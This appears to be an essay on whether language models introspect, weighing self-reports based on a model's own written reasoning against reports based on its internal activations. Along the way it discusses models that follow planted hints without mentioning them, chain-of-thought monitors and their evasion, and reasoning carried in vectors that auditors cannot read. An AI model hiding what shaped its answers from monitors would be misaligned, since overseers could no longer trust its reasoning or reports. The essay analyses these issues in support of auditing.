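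Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that does part of the computation. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is B" without mentioning it. But if a task needs more steps than the model can manage internally, it has to do some of the work in the text, where a reader can find it. Philosophers draw a similar distinction when they ask whether inner speech expresses a thought that already exists or is part of the thinking.

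The 2026 results are mixed in the same way. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested helped others predict models' decisions, but the summaries in Kontonis and colleagues' experiments left out information that their stored states still held.

### What a perfect record would leave open

If engineers solved this problem, a model's written reasoning would always list everything that had influenced its answer. The model could then read that the short connection had decided its answer and report this correctly every time.

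A model reading its own written reasoning would be introspecting on the lightweight account. Lindsey's internality requirement would still exclude its report, because the information would have passed through the text. The report would also fail the test that Song and colleagues propose, since an outsider with the same text could do just as well. More complete records would weaken the case for privileged access, because they would leave the model less to add.

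Introspection is easier to test when a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. Suppose a model follows a planted hint, doesn't mention it in its reasoning, and later says that the hint changed its answer. It can't have read this in the reasoning, but it could have noticed the hint in the question and guessed that it mattered. Researchers would therefore also need to include hints that the model saw and ignored. If the model could tell which hints had changed its answer better than an outside reader of the same conversation could, it would probably be using something besides the text.

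### Thinking aloud

The parity argument fails in its original form because none of the main accounts supports the similarity it assumes between reading and inner speech. If people overhear their thoughts, they start with words that only they can notice, and if they instead know their thoughts by saying them, they don't need to overhear anything.

A more modest version compares the model with someone who thinks aloud. In Vygotsky's theory, children talk themselves through a task, and the words guide what they do next even though their parents can hear them. An adult may say "No, I can't face Henry", hear how much she means it, and realise that she has decided. If she realises this by interpreting her own words, and if that counts as introspection, it is hard to see why a model's interpretation of its own reasoning shouldn't count too. The model would have to have produced the text itself,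 and the text would have to reflect the state that the model reports.

This version of the argument holds up, but it only requires treating the two cases alike. Kammerer and Frankish can do that by counting both as introspection, provided that the model's state is mental, and Carruthers can do it by counting neither. Premise 2 is also harder to defend here than it was for silent speech, because a colleague standing next to the woman could have drawn the same conclusion at the same moment.

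Wilkinson would say that she would have known her decision even with her ears plugged. Researchers could try a comparable test on a model by replacing the sentence about the 40-minute connection with one about the price, keeping the states stored for the sentences that follow, and asking the model why it chose the later flight. If it still mentioned the connection, it would have access to its reason by some means other than reading the text in front of it.

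## Where to draw the line between direct and mediated access

A model that still mentioned the short connection after someone had rewritten its reasoning would seem to have direct access to its reason. But "direct" could mean that no words carried the information, that nobody else could have seen the evidence, that the model didn't have to draw a conclusion, or that it didn't have to work out whose reason it was. A person with a headache fits all four descriptions, so in everyday life there is little need to choose between them, but language models often fit only some.

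### Words or activations

The simplest line separates words from activations, and Lindsey's internality requirement is close to this one. A model produces a word by randomly selecting one option and discarding the rest, and no such selection happens when it reads its stored states. The line is also practical, because experimenters can see which words a model has produced.

This line is hard to apply to models that reason without words. *Lapras* (2026) describes a language model for time series (measurements taken at successive moments) that produces no tokens while it reasons. At each step, the program takes the activations from the last layer, transforms them and feeds the result back in as the next input. Suppose the model that chose the later flight had reasoned like this, and then told the user that the connection was too short. Its report would satisfy internality, because no words had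 carried the reason. But the vectors would have carried it instead, just as the sentence about the 40 minutes did, and it would be odd if switching from words to vectors were enough to make a model able to introspect.

The format can also change by degrees. *Lapras* converts each vector into probabilities for the next token and measures their entropy. If the entropy is close to zero, nearly all the probability is on one token, and the vector is almost a word. If it is high, several tokens are still plausible.

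Text can work as storage. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that we should see a model's written reasoning as the state of a computation, not as an explanation of it. Each round of computation is limited, and the tokens are all that one round passes to the next. The stored keys and values are consistent with this, since the program can recompute them from the tokens. On this view, a model that rereads its reasoning is retrieving its own working state, whatever the words mean to a human reader.

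### How much a word can carry

A defender of the line could reply that words are a far narrower channel than activations. One bit settles one yes-or-no question, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

GPT-2 small stores 18,432 numbers for each token. At 16 bits per number, that is about 295,000 bits, more than 18,000 times as many as the token itself carries. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of systems in which models exchange vectors instead of text, Liu (2026) puts the raw capacity of a single activation vector at more than 40,000 bits. Liu also points out that drawing one token discards the other candidate tokens and their probabilities.

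In practice, tokens carry much less information than they could, because most of them are easy to predict. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) measured the written reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open model, and found averages of 1.0 to 1.3 bits per token out of a possible 17.2. Twenty such tokens carry 20 to 25 bits of a possible 344.

These figures exaggerate the difference, though, because the model calculates its stored states from the text. In the accountant example, the weights and six tokens, which together carry at most 100 bits, determine every number stored at "is". The stored states therefore contain the results of computation but no information beyond what is in the weights and the text. They contain more only when they can't be recomputed from the text, as when a researcher has injected a concept or a program has deleted part of the context.

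A model may also be unable to use most of what it stores. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of $m$ vectors as

$$C = m\, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is how many of a vector's numbers can usefully vary and $B$ is how many values of each number can be told apart. The paper adds that how much of this capacity is usable depends on what the reader can extract. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a model which of nine concepts they had injected, a perfect set of answers would have conveyed about 3.2 bits. The model fell well short of that, since even with the most successful prompt it never picked out "cats" or "bread".

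Self-reports don't need to carry much information. An answer of "HIGH" or "LOW" is one bit. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), which studies how much an AI agent has to write down to keep track of a task, calculates that the 110 to 281 bits its benchmark requires would fit into 7 to 17 tokens. Ordinary notes, with a line for each item, took about 20 tokens per item. A few sentences can therefore hold the answer to almost any question a user might ask a model about itself, but the usual problem is that the model never wrote the relevant fact down.

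If capacity is what matters, words and activations differ in degree. Liu's survey includes a system called CIPHER, in which a model sends the probability-weighted average of its candidate tokens' vectors. This carries more information than a word and less than a full internal state. Other systems send the activations from one layer, or all the stored keys and values. Lindsey says the stored states themselves range from the raw words to something like an intention.

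A report can depend on both the text and the model's stored states, and an experimenter can measure how much it depends on each. If changing the words while keeping the states alters the model's answer in 70% of trials, and changing the states while keeping the words alters it in 20%, the report depends mostly, but not entirely, on the text. Figures like these would be more informative than classifying the model's access as direct or mediated.

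### Who else could see the evidence

Drawing the line by whether information is public makes practical sense, because there is little point in asking a model about itself if anyone could get the answer by reading the transcript.

However, an outsider can read only the text unless they have the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can also recompute the states from the text and, in principle, recover the text from the states, so neither is private from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same set of activations. The activations therefore determine the text exactly, although recovering it may take a lot of computation.

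Privacy also isn't enough to make access direct. If a woman reads the only remaining copy of a letter in a locked room, nobody else can see her evidence, but she is still only reading a letter. Song and colleagues, who make an advantage over outsiders central to their definition of introspection, concede something similar about activations. A model might have a very efficient shortcut to the value of a single artificial neuron, but they think most people wouldn't call that introspection, probably because the state is too low-level. They suggest amending the definition to exclude such states.

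### Whether the model has to draw a conclusion

Someone with a headache doesn't infer it from anything, whereas Gemini had to reason from a strange sentence to a high sampling temperature. Most people probably have this contrast in mind when they call self-knowledge direct.

A model can draw a conclusion from something that only it has. Lederman and Mahowald think that the models they tested detected an injection internally and then guessed what it was about, often guessing "apple". They compare this with their reading of Nisbett and Wilson, in which people get a real signal that something is unusual and then invent an explanation of what it is. Under a rule against inference, the model's "yes" to having detected an injection would count as introspection and its "apple" would not, even though both come from the same internal event.

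A system can also avoid inference without knowing anything about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable and works without inference, but nothing in it represents the activations *as* the system's own states. The paper compares this with ordinary computer programs, which use the values in their memory, while "reflective" programs can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Language models use their activations in everything they do, so merely using an activation can't be introspection. Otherwise a model that labels a film review as positive would be introspecting on its representation of the review.

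A similar difficulty arises with people. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes an imaginary condition called introspective blindsight, in which someone reliably guesses the right answers to questions about their own mind without the experience of introspecting. Their brain might reach those answers through a long chain of unconscious inferences, or without any inferences. The post leaves open whether this would be introspection. The question is even harder for a language model, because there is no agreed way to decide which of the calculations in its layers are inferences.

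### Whose state it is

The ownership line comes from the idea that introspection is a way of knowing about *oneself*. In the philosopher A. Boyle's version, which Zakharova adopts, the information must be self-specifying, meaning that if it shows something is happening, it also shows whom it is happening to. The thinker then needs no further belief about whose state it is. A transcript isn't self-specifying, since someone else might have written it.

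Drawing the line at stored states seems safer, but a model with a swapped cache could report another model's plan as its own. Some engineers swap caches on purpose. Liu describes systems in which one model passes its keys and values to another, which can then continue as if it had processed the first model's context itself.

Evans could treat an occasional swap as a deviant case. That reply works for a chatbot that only uses its own cache, but not for a group of agents that routinely exchange caches, because their stored states don't normally carry information about only one agent. So the same model could meet the ownership requirement in one product and fail it in another.

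### Seven cases

The table applies four tests, one from each main position in this debate. Every report is assumed to be true. The outside reader can see all of the words, including hidden reasoning, but not the weights or activations.

| Case | Did the state help to cause the report? | Did its influence avoid the produced words? | Does the reporter do better than an outside reader? | Is misidentification ruled out? |
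|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature guess from a visible sentence | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same guess in hidden reasoning | Yes | No | No | Only if nobody else can write there |
| A forced word disowned by means of stored states | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Disputed |
| A transcript given to a fresh copy of the same model | Through the text | Only for the copy's own states | Sometimes | No |
| The same transcript given to a different model | Through the text | No | No | No |
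| Reasoning passed forward as vectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A person reading an old diary | Yes | No | Only if she remembers more | No |

The two temperature guesses differ only in who sees the sentence, so hiding it could at most help with misidentification.

A model that disowns the forced word "bread" by consulting its stored prediction has used the internal route. It still may not be better at spotting the forced word than an outside reader, who can see that "bread" doesn't fit the sentence. The model's advantage would show up only if the forced word fit the sentence well and the model had been about to say something else. The last column is disputed because Shoemaker and Evans disagree about how much the mere possibility of a swapped cache matters.

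The vectors do better on the third test. A reader of the transcript would see the flight times and the recommendation but none of the reasoning. Someone with the weights could decode some of the reasoning, and could also reproduce all of it by running a second copy of the model on the same prompt. This is possible because the program samples no tokens while the model reasons, so the prompt and the weights determine every vector. Written reasoning involves random sampling, so a second copy would need the transcript to repeat it.

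Suppose a different model is given the same transcript, reads "an accountant", and outputs "I had that word in mind". The original model's plan helped cause this statement through the words it had written. The statement would be true if "I" referred to the original model, but it refers to the second one. The lightweight account excludes the report only because it requires the state to belong to the model that makes the report, so it also needs a way to decide which model that is.

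The diary resembles the text route most closely. A woman finds an entry from 20 years ago about how frightened she was before an exam. Her fear caused the entry, and the entry now causes her to say that she was frightened. A friend could read it just as well, and she could be mistaken if the diary was her sister's. If the entry also reminds her of a quarrel that morning that she never wrote down, she knows something the friend doesn't, and that knowledge comes from her memory rather than from the words. Similarly, a model's stored states can hold more information than the summary it wrote.

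Zakharova adds that novelists write convincing diaries for people who never existed. A text, including a model's reflections on itself, can therefore read like introspection when nobody was introspecting.

### The fresh copy

The fresh copy is the hardest case in the table. It has the original model's weights and receives the full accountant conversation. It recomputes the states at "is", including the *accountant* features, and uses them to answer that it had "accountant" in mind.

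The copy computed its features from the six words that the researchers had supplied before the original model wrote anything, so the original's features didn't cause them. The original had computed its own features from the same words, which is why either set indicates what the other contains. The original plan influenced the copy only through the words "an accountant". So if the copy's answer is about the original run, it is accurate largely because of this common source. If the answer is about the copy's own state at "is", it meets the causal and internality requirements in the ordinary way.

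A server that clears its memory overnight leaves the original model in the same position as the copy the next morning. So if the copy isn't introspecting on what the original did, neither is the original once the memory is cleared. Whether the model was introspecting would then depend on how much memory the server had, and neither the model nor the user could detect the difference.

Rounding can make a small difference. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that processing the same text in separate parts shifted a small model's token scores by up to 1.25, enough to change the odds between two tokens by a factor of about 3.5. These shifts depend on the order of the arithmetic and contain no information about the earlier plan.

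It seems better to identify a model's state by its weights and full context than by the particular run. The original and the copy are then in the same state, and either can report it. This stretches the causal requirement, since the cause of the report now only has to be a state of the same kind. It also has no clear parallel in people, who can't be restarted from a transcript.

Researchers could also use the fresh copy as a control by asking it and the original model the same question many times and comparing the answers. If the answers differ by more than rounding can explain, the original must be using something that the transcript didn't restore, such as an injected concept or a passage that the program has since deleted. If they don't, the original may still be using its stored states, but those states hold only what the text and the weights could also supply.

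### Whether the text is part of the mind

All of this assumes that a model's text is in some way outside the model. Comșa and Shanahan concede that the line between internal and external is blurry, citing the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the head.

Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same part for Otto as memory does for her, so he too believed that the museum was at that address before he looked it up. They required that Otto always have the notebook with him, consult it easily and trust it automatically. They suggested, less confidently, that he must also have consciously endorsed the information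 at some point.

A model's context meets some of these conditions better than Otto's notebook does. The context is always available to the model, and every token the model produces draws on it. It is less certain that the model trusts its context, since Claude models often disowned words that Lindsey had put in their replies. If the context is nevertheless part of the model's mind, information that passes through it never leaves the mind, so the internality requirement excludes nothing.

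The argument doesn't fully rescue the text route, because counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind doesn't make the notebook harder for others to read. His wife could look up the address as easily as he could, and someone could slip in a forged page. If the notebook is part of his mind, other people can inspect part of his mind directly. The tests for an advantage over outsiders and for misidentification therefore give the same results as before.

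The temperature case also differs from Otto's because Otto wrote down the address and only has to look it up, whereas Gemini's elephant sentence doesn't state its temperature. Even if that sentence were part of Gemini's mind, Gemini would still have to work out the temperature from the sentence's style, just as Otto might work out from his shaky handwriting that he had been upset.

### Naming the route

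*Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that philosophers already use "introspection" for several things, including an inner sense that scans the mind, a belief about one's own mental states, and the same sort of inference people make about others. Researchers could keep the word for all of these and always state the route, instead of looking for a single line. Gemini's verdict on its elephant sentence would be "introspection by text". A report that depended on stored states would be "introspection by an internal route". A report that used both routes would need a label for each claim.

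This qualifier would prevent many arguments between people who agree about the mechanism, but it has two drawbacks. Writers can easily drop it, and readers of a headline saying that a model "can introspect" will infer much more than that it read its own sentence. Also, nobody knows which route a model used in ordinary conversations, so most self-reports would have to be labeled "route unknown".

Naming the route also doesn't settle how much the report is worth. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level signals in their own activations, in a setting where the researchers could check what caused the reports. The paper says that its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without such training, and that a proper test would train a different model to predict the same answers. A label should therefore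 name the observer as well as the route. The definition that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use partly does this, because it requires a report to be accurate, causally linked to the state, and impossible for outsiders to produce "without special access".

### Using self-reports as evidence

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether a planted hint changed its answer, and the model says it did. If the model inferred this from its transcript, the auditor can check the report against the transcript but learns nothing that a careful reading wouldn't show. If the model drew on its internal states instead, the report may reveal something the transcript leaves out, but only someone with access to the activations can check it. The reports that could tell an auditor the most are therefore also the hardest to verify. Reasoning in vectors would make this worse by removing text that auditors can now read.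 Liu raises the same concern about agents that exchange vectors, and recommends natural language wherever people need to oversee the work.

The line between public and private evidence matters most when deciding who should ask a model about itself. A user with only a chat window might learn a good deal from the model's report, even if the developer learns nothing from it because they can run the model again without the hint.

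An auditor who cares whether a report relies on inference should assess its claims separately. "Something influenced me" and "it was the professor's remark" may rest on different evidence, and Lederman and Mahowald's results are a reason to trust claims like the first more than claims like the second.

Before relying on what a model says about "my reasoning", the auditor needs to check whether the reasoning is the model's own. That requires records of who wrote each part of the context, whether anyone has edited it, and which model computed the stored states. The model usually can't supply this information, but the company running it can keep a log.
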